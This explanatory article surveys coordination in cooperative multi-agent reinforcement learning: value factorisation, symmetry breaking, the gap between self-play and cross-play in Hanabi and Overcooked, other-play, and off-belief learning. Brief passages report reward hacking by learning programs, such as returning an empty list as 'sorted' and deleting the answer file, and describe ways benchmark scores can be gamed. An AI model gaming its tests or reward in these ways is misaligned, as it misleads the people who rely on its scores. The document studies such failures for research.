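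The sum works for the taxis with permits, which earn 2 if each makes the trip it has a permit for, 0 if they swap trips, and 1 if both make the same trip. If each taxi's value is 1 for the trip it has a permit for and 0 for the other, the sums equal all four payoffs.

Now let two agents earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Researchers call this the XOR game. An additive function would need

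Q₁(a) + Q₂(b) = 1, Q₁(b) + Q₂(a) = 1, Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) = 0 and Q₁(b) + Q₂(b) = 0.

The first two equations make the four values add up to 2, and the last two make them add up to 0, so no values can satisfy all four. A monotonic function fails too. If agent 1 values a at least as highly as b, then a must be at least as good as b whatever the partner plays, but a is worse when the partner plays a. If agent 1 instead values b at least as highly as a, the same contradiction arises when the partner plays b.

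The table gives the closest approximations, measured by squared error when all four joint actions are equally common. Several monotonic functions are equally close, and the third row shows one of them.

| | Both play a | 1 plays a, 2 plays b | 1 plays b, 2 plays a | Both play b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Additive** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Monotonic, separate functions** | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
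| **Monotonic, one shared function** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The additive fit gives no guidance. With separate functions, the monotonic fit can lead the agents to one solution, but it assigns the other a value no higher than that of a failure. With one shared function, both agents prefer the same action, so they earn 0.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the problem extends to every factorisation in which the best joint actions are exactly the combinations of each agent's best actions. Under that condition, if several joint actions tie for best, each agent can take its action from any of them and the result is still a best joint action. In the XOR game, mixing the two best joint actions in this way can produce a worse one. They also fitted three such methods to the game's payoffs, and none brought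 the error to zero.

Functions of small groups of agents can represent more than functions of single agents. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) tested a game that rewards six agents for dividing evenly between two actions. A sum with one term for every pair of agents ranked the joint actions almost perfectly, while a sum over three random pairs did not. In a second game, the team earned a reward only if exactly one agent sent a message. Every factorisation they tried overrated the case in which nobody sent one. With terms for pairs, agents also can't choose actions from their own values alone, so they need a joint procedure to find the best combination.

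### How identical agents can divide a task

A shared policy can solve the XOR game if something in its input distinguishes the agents. The main ways to distinguish them differ in what they require while the agents act.

| Method | What it requires during execution |
|---|---|
| Separate policies | Each agent runs the policy trained for its position |
| Identity as an input | A unique label for each agent, with the same meaning as in training |
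| Acting in sequence | An agreed order, and a message about each action before the next agent chooses |
| Ranked random numbers | One broadcast from every agent, and a common rule for using the ranks |

The simplest option is to give the shared policy each agent's identity as an input. Fu and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to change places, so one has to wait. A shared policy without identities scored −0.64, while separate policies and a shared policy with identities both reached the optimum of −0.48. On ten StarCraft II maps, adding identities to a shared policy raised the win rate on nine, in one case from 35% to 89%. Separate policies did poorly on several maps with larger teams, where there is more to learn and less data for each policy.

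Giving agents an identity allows them to behave differently, but they may not learn to do so. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared the three arrangements on repeated games that reward either different or identical actions.

| Average reward | Separate policies | Shared policy | Shared policy with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different actions, 2 agents** | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
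| **Different actions, 16 agents** | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| **Identical actions, 2 agents** | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| **Identical actions, 16 agents** | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Tessera and colleagues trace the weak results with identities to conflicting updates. When two agents with similar observations need different actions, an update to the shared network that helps one hurts the other. When they removed the observations and left only the identity, the conflict almost vanished and the agents did better in the game that rewards different actions. To fix this, they use a second network that turns each identity into a separate set of policy weights. This method performed as well as separate policies in a task where agents have to spread out.

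Identical copies of a language model also need more than a label to coordinate. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of a model collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With no randomness in their outputs, the copies never finished. They collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again, even when the prompts named one "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels did not determine which balls each should take. Across a wider set of tasks, the success rate was 99.6% when each copy was prompted to derive a division of the work from the scene and take the part that matched its role, compared with 71.1% when each copy tried to predict the other.

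*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in one-off games among copies of 13 models. Games that reward players for choosing different actions were the hardest. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible outcome, while two stronger commercial models did much better. Each copy played as Player 1 or Player 2, which could have served as an identity, but the study did not test whether the stronger models used it.

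Acting in sequence avoids the need for fixed roles. The second agent chooses after learning what the first did, so the joint policy is π₁(u₁) × π₂(u₂ | u₁). This is not a product policy and can mix several solutions without producing failures. Fu and colleagues rewarded four agents for choosing four different actions. Separate policies always settled on one of the 24 solutions, while sequential agents learned to use all of them. But agents wait longer as the team grows, and Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents must already agree on who goes first, which is itself the coordination problem that acting in sequence was meant to solve.

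Randomness can supply the order. A single coin that every agent sees doesn't help here, since identical agents would respond to it identically. Each agent has to draw its own number and show it to the others. If n identical agents each choose among K options, Yuan and colleagues show that the chance that all their choices differ is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (n − 1)/K).

If two agents each pick one of two tasks uniformly at random, they pick different tasks with probability 1/2. If each agent first draws a random ten-digit binary number, there are 1,024 possible numbers, and the two agents' numbers differ 99.9% of the time. The agents can then rank themselves by number and assign the tasks by rank.

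Patil and colleagues built a ranking of agents into a neural network by having each agent ignore teammates with lower numbers. In the XOR game, their method succeeded every time, while ordinary shared policies succeeded half the time if they randomised and never if they took their most likely action. Unstructured noise inside the network did no better. In a StarCraft task, the method won 50% of battles with a larger team than it had trained on, and versions without the ranking won none. But it won only 83% of battles in the original task, which the other versions always won. It also failed to learn the XOR game with five agents and five actions, where random play succeeds less than 4% of the time, so the agents have little to learn from.

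Sometimes the environment breaks the tie. When agents collected food that reappeared at random places, their different positions were enough to break it, and Patil and colleagues' ranking gave no further benefit. Agents can also do without messages if a task repeats. As in Boutilier's matching game, they can choose at random until they succeed and then keep their choices. This rule needs randomness. *LoopBench* (2025), in which language-model agents on a ring must choose colours that differ from their neighbours', leaves out deterministic greedy rules because they provably fail on symmetric rings.

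None of these methods specifies which job goes with which label or rank, so separate training runs can assign the jobs differently. If taxi 1 from one run is paired with taxi 2 from another, both may drive to work.

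## When the training score misleads

A designer could not predict that collision from the training scores, because each run ends with a pair of taxis that earns the full reward of 2. The problem appears only when someone pairs taxis from different runs and measures what they earn.

### Scoring partners and strangers

Suppose training runs A and B each produce a joint policy for two agents, (A₁, A₂) and (B₁, B₂). Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the self-play score of one run and the cross-play score of two runs as

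SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂) and XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

Every run supplies a policy for each position, so two runs can be paired in two ways. The cross-play score averages both pairings because the runs may work together in one but not in the other.

With K runs, researchers collect the results in a K × K *cross-play matrix*. The entry in row i and column j is the reward when agent 1 comes from run i and agent 2 from run j. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other K(K − 1) entries is the average cross-play score. The difference between these means is the self-play–cross-play gap. Here is the matrix for three runs of the matching game, where runs 1 and 2 happened to learn action a and run 3 learned action b.

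| | Agent 2 from run 1 | Agent 2 from run 2 | Agent 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 from run 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 from run 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 from run 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average self-play score is 1 and the average cross-play score is 1/3, although no pair earns 1/3. Large matrices often have the same pattern, with blocks of compatible runs and near-total failure elsewhere, so the full matrix or the median can be more informative than the mean. The entries are also not independent, since three bad runs out of eight affect 36 of the 56 off-diagonal entries. Wolski and colleagues therefore estimate their margins of error from pairings that use each run only once.

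The runs in such a matrix usually differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, whereas independent developers would also write different programs. To test whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of one program by varying details such as the type of neural network, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained each version with eight seeds and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their own partners. In Yokai, a cooperative game, agents scored an average of 4.89 with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions. Seeds were therefore a fair substitute for separate programs here. However, one team wrote all the versions and tested only one game and one learning rule (other-play, designed for playing with strangers).

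### Private codes in Hanabi

Much of the evidence on cross-play comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team builds one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard recovers one. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game. The team scores a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25, although some shuffles make 25 impossible.

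Because hints are scarce, good players also draw conclusions from which hint their partner chose to give. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compared how often plays fail with how often they would fail if hints meant only what they literally state. For example, if the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card and three of them are playable, the literal chance of failure is 5/8. In 425 games recorded on a Hanabi website, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. The cards they chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the cards that looked safest on the literal reading would have failed 15.6% of the time. The website's community publishes its conventions, so these players probably rely on them more than casual players do.

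Agents that learn together can develop conventions too, but nobody publishes them. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 pairs of agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. The runs used different seeds and network layouts. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners (self-play) and 2.52 with agents from other runs (cross-play). A variant that also learned to predict whether each card was playable averaged 24.09 in self-play and 17.65 in cross-play. The two methods differ by 0.12 points in self-play and by about 15 in cross-play.

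Hu and colleagues looked for the cause by tabulating how each agent responded to its partner's last action. One SAD agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. The agent it played worst with took that hint to mean "play your second card". Either meaning works if both agents use it, but if they use different meanings, they can lose a life each time the hint is given. The rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike, so a code that assigns a different meaning to each colour has 5! = 120 equally good versions.

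Twenty members of a board game club played with a self-play agent. The teams averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, so their own skill does not explain the low score.

Unlike the agents that averaged 2.52 in cross-play, this one scored 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, and 23.99 with its own partner. Hu and colleagues had picked it for its cross-play score. Its training runs had largely converged on compatible play, but that play did not work well with people. A high cross-play score among runs of one method is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with any other kind of partner.

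### Recent measurements

Standard methods still produce large gaps between self-play and cross-play scores. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that five pairs trained with independent PPO, a common policy gradient method, averaged 24.04 in self-play and 4.02 in cross-play. The median cross-play score was 0.12, so a few compatible pairings account for most of the average.

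The gap depends heavily on the weight given to the entropy bonus in training, a setting that designers might regard as minor. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained the same method with different weights, then had the agents always take their most likely action. The lower weight in the table is 0.01, and the higher one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

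| Players | Self-play, lower weight | Cross-play, lower weight | Self-play, higher weight | Cross-play, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A designer who chose the weight by self-play score would pick the lower one in every row. That choice gains less than one point with the training partners and loses between 9 and 24 points with unfamiliar partners. At the lower weight, the cross-play score falls almost to zero as the team grows, as the matching game would suggest, since each extra player brings another set of conventions.

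In Yokai, however, raising the weight closed the gap only when the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. In two-player Hanabi, agents that remembered only their latest observation needed much higher weights than agents with a longer memory to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a short memory forces agents to convey more with each action, which makes them rely on more specialised codes.

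Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games. An independent PPO agent averaged 10.16 points with these stand-ins, which averaged 22.76 with one another. The 10.16 is hard to compare with the 9.15 from the board game club because Dizdarević and colleagues give zero points for a game that ends with the third lost life, whereas Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points.

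Language models may not show the same drop. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between those averages, although the evidence is preliminary. The two models had not trained together at the game, so they could not have developed a private code for it.

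### Gaps with another cause

Besides having incompatible conventions, agents can do worse with strangers because they never encountered in training the situations that strangers create. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The bulb identifies the animal whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need a convention. Yet agents that trained together failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

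The same thing happens in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for each dish they deliver. A new partner may move differently or leave a plate on an unusual counter, and an agent that has never seen the kitchen in that state can stop working altogether. Gessler and colleagues collected situations from games between agents from different training runs and used them as starting points for further training, in which each agent still played only with its own partner.

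| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

They conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes mostly from unfamiliar situations. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 to 8, and weaker for Coordination Ring, where it fell from 118 to 71. Two other kitchens had almost no gap.

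Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which the agents have different information, to create a need for conventions. In one, only the first cook can see which recipe to make, and that cook can press a button to reveal it to the other for a penalty. Agents that trained together avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their own partners but −55 in cross-play, where they were paired with strangers and often stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish. Training from varied starting points raised the cross-play score only to −17. In another new kitchen, where a cook can infer the recipe by watching which ingredients its partner uses, the same training raised cross-play from 36 to 112. Incompatible conventions and too little variety in starting points can therefore both contribute to the gap between the two scores,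 and the cross-play score alone does not separate them.

### The Goodhart argument

The case for treating private conventions as an instance of Goodhart's law has four premises.

1. The reward is correct. When a team earns more, it has done the task better.
2. Training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the reward with one particular partner, which is learning at the same time.
3. The designer wants a high value of V(π₁) = E[J(π₁, σ)], where the average runs over the partners σ that the agent will meet in use.
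4. Optimisation exploits the difference between J and V by building private conventions, which raise the reward with the training partner and lower it with others.

If all four hold, a rising training score can accompany falling performance in use. A game from Forkel and colleagues allows an exact calculation.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
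| **Agent 1 plays b** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both agents in a team start by playing c, then shift towards a until each plays it with probability x. Both play a with probability x², which gives a reward of 2, and every other outcome gives 1, so their self-play score is 1 + x². Suppose also that half of all teams shift towards b instead. An agent that has learned a scores 1 + x² with a stranger who shifted the same way and 1 − 3x² with one who shifted the other way, for an average of 1 − x². Every gain in self-play therefore brings an equal expected loss with strangers. At the end of training, the teammates score 2 together and an average of 0 with strangers, whereas they would have scored 1 with anyone if they had kept playing c.

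The two scores can rise together. A Hanabi agent that cannot recognise a playable card does badly with every partner, so early training should raise both J and V. The scores diverge when the remaining gains come mainly from conventions.

This pattern partly matches two of the forms of Goodhart's law in David Manheim's post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. In the *regressional* form, a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The self-play score can be split into V and the difference J − V, but training produces that difference, whereas noise arises by chance. In the *extremal* form, a relationship between proxy and goal that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. This form better fits the change from early to late training.

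### Misspecified rewards and other multi-agent failures

In ordinary reward misspecification, the first premise is false. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and another that deleted the file containing the answers it was supposed to match. An observer would see that these programs had failed despite their high scores, but would see two SAD agents play an excellent game of Hanabi together.

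The two problems also call for different tests. A misspecified reward can stay high in use even when the outcome is bad, so the designer has to check the outcome another way. With private conventions, the score falls as soon as the agents play with strangers, as it did in Hanabi, from 23.97 to 2.52. Rewriting the reward would not help much in that case, because it already ranks the outcomes correctly. The designer has to change the training partners or the way the agents learn.

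Manheim argues that systems of several agents can fail in ways that a single optimiser cannot, and divides these failures into five modes.

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible |
| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits gaps in another's model of the world |
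| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false or selected evidence |
| Goal co-option | One agent takes control of the system that another runs on or relies on |

Clashing conventions belong to the second mode, but Manheim's model of this mode for agents with identical goals concerns wasted effort. Agents bid for a resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If two agents with 10 units of money each bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 units left to use it. If each bids 5, the shares are the same but each has only 5 units left. Both would gain from lower bids, and neither has misunderstood the other. The kitchen failures in Overcooked are closer to accidental steering, because one cook's harmless habits create a situation the other cannot handle.

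In an aside in the same paper, Manheim describes a problem closer to the one with self-play, in which a system helps produce the data used to judge it. For example, a crime predictor sends more police to an area, and their patrols then find more crime there. Manheim suspects that self-play is especially prone to this, because the feedback reinforces whatever errors the system already makes. A Hanabi agent learning what a hint means is in a similar position, because the partner that confirms the meaning learned it from the agent. Manheim doesn't count this kind of feedback among the five modes, but treats it as something that can make them worse.

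### Where the label fits

Whether the training score misleads depends on how the designer will use the team. If a company trains ten warehouse robots together and installs the same ten, each robot works with the partners it trained with, so the third premise introduces no difference between V and J. Private signals are then harmless, and they may be the best way to use a narrow communication channel. V and J differ again if the company later replaces one robot with another from a new training run.

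A team that settles for a worse equilibrium has a different problem, because its score is accurate but lower than it could be. This happens when both agents play b and score 1 in the game that pays 2 for a and 1 for b, and when learners earn 7 instead of 11 in the climbing game. In both cases the agents have failed to optimise the measure, whereas Goodhart's law concerns optimisation that succeeds on the measure but fails on the goal.

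Bob's failure in the guessing game is a borderline case. The self-play score overstates how well Bob will do with strangers, but Bob gained nothing by ignoring the other bulbs, which never appeared in training. This is closer to ordinary overfitting, and broader experience fixes it without changing how Alice and Bob communicate.

The fourth premise also describes a tendency that depends on the game and the learning method. With the higher entropy weight, two-player Hanabi teams scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, so strongly optimising the training score does not always produce a private code. The argument fails more fundamentally in two-player zero-sum games, because their equilibria are interchangeable.

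Developers can also game the training score when cross-play replaces self-play as the target. The crudest way is to train every run from the same seed. All the runs then produce the same policy and cooperate perfectly with each other, but they are no better prepared for other partners. Muglich and colleagues rule this out by forbidding developers to agree on seeds. They also describe a subtler method, in which developers choose one good policy for a particular game and design a learning rule that always leads to it. To prevent this, they require that a learning rule for cooperating with strangers not be tailored to a single game.

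The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is an even worse target than the cross-play score, because agents that earn nothing with any partner have no gap. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, a method from Muglich and colleagues reduced the gap from about 156 to 12. Cross-play improved from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81, which accounts for 94% of the reduction in the gap.

Dizdarević and colleagues try to prevent this kind of gaming by keeping their humanlike partners secret. Developers must register in advance, and each registration allows one remote evaluation of 1,000 games, so nobody can train against the partners directly. But the partners learned from players who all follow one family of published conventions. An agent could therefore score well by learning those conventions and still confuse someone who plays Hanabi without them.

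## Learning rules that lead strangers to compatible policies

Developers who cannot train their agents together can still agree on how each of them will train. Hu and colleagues study this as *zero-shot coordination*, which means playing well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. Their example is cars from different manufacturers that meet in unfamiliar traffic. The developers must agree on one learning rule before they see the games their agents will play. Once they have a game, each developer runs the rule alone, keeps one agent from the team it produces, and sends that agent to play with the others' agents. The developers aren't allowed to choose a policy for the game together. They also can't rely on shared names for its parts, since lever 3 in one program may be lever 7 in another.

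In *ad hoc teamwork*, an older problem, an agent must work with whatever teammates it finds. In zero-shot coordination, the partner's developer is also trying to be compatible, so developers can use some solutions that would be foolish for one agent to adopt alone.

### Ten levers

In an example from Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten levers at the same moment and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1, nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers have to guess, and they match one time in ten.

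If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, a team that trains together will still settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Two teams that train separately pick the same lever with probability 1/9, so strangers from these teams earn about 0.11 on average. Strangers can do better by both pulling the 0.9 lever, which they can each identify because it is the only one that differs from the rest. They then earn 0.9 every time, compared with an average of 0.1 when all ten levers paid the same.

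Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, the expected reward is

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9,

which is highest at x = 1. It also has a low point at x ≈ 0.11. Below that value the reward rises as x falls, so gradient learning can still slide down to x = 0 and stop at 1/9.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues propose a rule called *other-play*, which makes an arbitrary choice among identical levers unprofitable during training. It uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged:

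P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(u)) = P(s′ | s, u), R(φ(s), φ(u)) = R(s, u) and O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(u)) = O(o | s, u),

where P, R and O are the transition, reward and observation functions. In the lever game, every reshuffling of the nine levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, which gives 9! = 362,880 of them, and none moves the 0.9 lever. For a robot in a square room with a goal in the middle, swapping "up" and "down" is a symmetry if the map flips too. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to reorder the colours.

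A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π always pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π) always pulls lever 7. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises

J_OP(π) = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where the average runs over all the symmetries with equal weight. A team that always pulls lever 3 earns 1 in self-play but only 1/9 under this objective, because its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers. A team that pulls the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 under both.

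To train with this objective, a program shows each agent its own reshuffled version of the game in every episode. A Hanabi card that looks red to one agent may look blue to the other, so the agents can't develop a code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard". The reshuffling works with any self-play method. In the lever game, agents trained by other-play earned 0.9 both with their own partners and with strangers, over 30 random seeds.

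The argument for other-play starts from the fact that relabelling both agents in the same way does not change their expected reward, so J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂). Relabelling one agent at random therefore gives the same expected reward as relabelling each agent separately at random. Suppose two developers have no shared labels. If their learning rule can end at π, it can just as easily end at φ(π), because nothing in the game favours one over the other. Each developer therefore sends what amounts to a randomly relabelled agent, and when two such agents meet, their expected reward is J_OP(π). Since other-play looks for the policy that maximises J_OP, Hu and colleagues conclude that no other rule does better when both developers use it, and that neither developer gains by switching to a different rule alone.

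In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score of SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32. For the variant that also learns to predict which cards are playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores fell by less than 0.05 points in both cases. These results date from 2020, and later rules have done better. Other-play also seems to work despite differences in programming, since Wolski and colleagues found almost no loss when they paired agents from different versions of an other-play program.

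In the trial with board game players, teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% for teams with the self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The sample is small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

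Other-play blocks only codes that treat symmetrical things differently. One SAD agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Reshuffling the colours doesn't change this code, so other-play allows it, but a partner who doesn't know the code will misread the hint.

Developers can also build the symmetries into the policy itself. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) designed a neural network that, when a situation is relabelled, relabels its actions in the same way. They used it to improve the cross-play of already trained Hanabi agents. A related correction averages a finished policy over its relabelled versions, but it did little for agents with thoroughly private codes. In a later test by Muglich and colleagues, averaging over the 120 colour orders raised the median cross-play score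 of ordinary PPO agents only from 0.12 to 0.14.

### Ties that relabelling cannot break

The argument for other-play assumes that the objective has a single best policy, apart from relabelled copies of it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this assumption can fail in a game with two levers and two rounds. The agents earn 1 when they pull the same lever and lose 1 when they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

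The levers and the agents are identical, so in the first round both agents have to guess. If they pull different levers, they have to guess again. If they pull the same lever, both can repeat it or both can switch to the other one. Either plan has an expected reward of 0 in the first round and 1/2 in the second, and both plans are optimal under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and the expected total falls to −1/2. In the experiments, other-play produced the two plans about equally often, so two strangers could expect a total of roughly 0 instead of 1/2.

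Other-play can't break this tie between "repeat" and "switch", because no renaming of the levers turns one into the other. Adding a third lever breaks the tie. After a match, agents should repeat, because switching would leave two levers to guess between. After a miss, both should move to the one lever that neither has pulled. Muglich and colleagues calculate that agents who follow this plan match 4/3 times on average over the two rounds.

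Treutlein and colleagues fix other-play by having each developer train several policies, score them all with the same function, and keep the highest-scoring one. The function must not depend on labels, so they first rewrite the record of each game, calling the first lever that appears 0 and the next new lever 1. Repeating a lever is then recorded as 0, 0 and switching as 0, 1, whichever lever came first. A neural network with fixed random weights turns the rewritten record into a number. When each developer had 32 policies to choose from, cross-play came close to the theoretical best in both games tested. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for developers who share no labels.

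They then object to their own solution because the random network is an arbitrary convention. Developers who can share it have already coordinated on the kind of detail that the problem was meant to rule out. Some tie-breakers are less arbitrary, such as a preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating.

In their other test game, however, no tie-breaker seems reasonable. The agents play two rounds of matching, and then agent 1 alone has an unrelated task in a third round. This extra task makes the agents distinguishable, so under the optimal policies for other-play, one of them changes levers after a miss, but nothing about the task suggests which one it should be. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to guess again, even though this scores lower under other-play. They propose a stricter version of the problem, in which developers may share general ideas but no random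 seeds, parameters or code, and they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes that need by restricting what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. The paper illustrates the method with a game called Cat and Dog, in which Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light bulb, which doesn't affect the reward; remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which lowers the reward by 5; or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the pet, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for 0.5.

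| What happens | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Alice signals, and Bob knows her code | 10 |
| Alice signals, and Bob applies a code from another training run | 0 |
| Alice signals, and Bob ignores the light and declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Alice removes the barrier, and Bob guesses | 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |

"On" can mean cat or dog, and both codes work equally well. Agents that train together learn one of them and earn 10. Strangers earn 10 if their codes agree and −10 if they don't, which averages 0. Removing the barrier is the best plan for strangers, but language models often choose a code anyway, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

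Off-belief learning starts from a fixed base policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and computes a new policy π₁. At every step, π₁ takes the action that would be best if all past actions had come from π₀ and all future actions would come from π₁. In Cat and Dog, Bob therefore treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. It gives him no information about the pet, so a guess is worth 0 on average, and he declines to guess and takes 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, he can see the pet whatever her reasons were, so he guesses correctly and earns 10. Alice expects this, so she compares 0.5 for signalling, 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier, and she removes it.

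An agent that learned the best response to a random partner would not find this plan. If Bob chose among his three options at random, removing the barrier would earn about −4.8 on average, so Alice would end the game for a reward of 1. Off-belief learning separates the assumption about past actions from the assumption about future ones, so Alice can count on Bob to play competently later without either of them treating past actions as coded signals.

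The method gives a unique result for any given π₀. Beliefs about the past come from π₀ and stay fixed, which determines the value of each possible last move, then the value of the moves before it, and so on back to the start. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities. In self-play, by contrast, Bob's reading of the light depends on Alice's policy, and her policy depends on his reading, so either code can persist once both agents use it.

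In Hanabi, the first level of off-belief learning plays without conventions. It averaged 20.92 points in self-play using literal information alone. For more than 60% of the cards they played, these agents knew both the colour and the number. Each level can then serve as the base policy for the next. A second-level agent assumes that its partner has been acting sensibly. For instance, if the partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason against it. The last column of the table shows scores with a program trained to imitate people's play on a board game website.

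| Rule | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

In the same study, other-play in Hanabi consistently produced agents that use number hints to tell a partner to play a card. Adding a small reward for colour hints early in training produced agents that use colour hints instead. When the two kinds of agent played together, they averaged only 4.05 points. Fourth-level off-belief agents averaged 21.78 with the colour-hinting agents and 14.46 with the number-hinting ones.

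The guarantee of a unique result weakens in practice. Even in Cat and Dog, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels, because errors in rarely visited situations grew from one level to the next. The guarantee also requires agents to take turns. If they choose simultaneously and only once, they have no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play.

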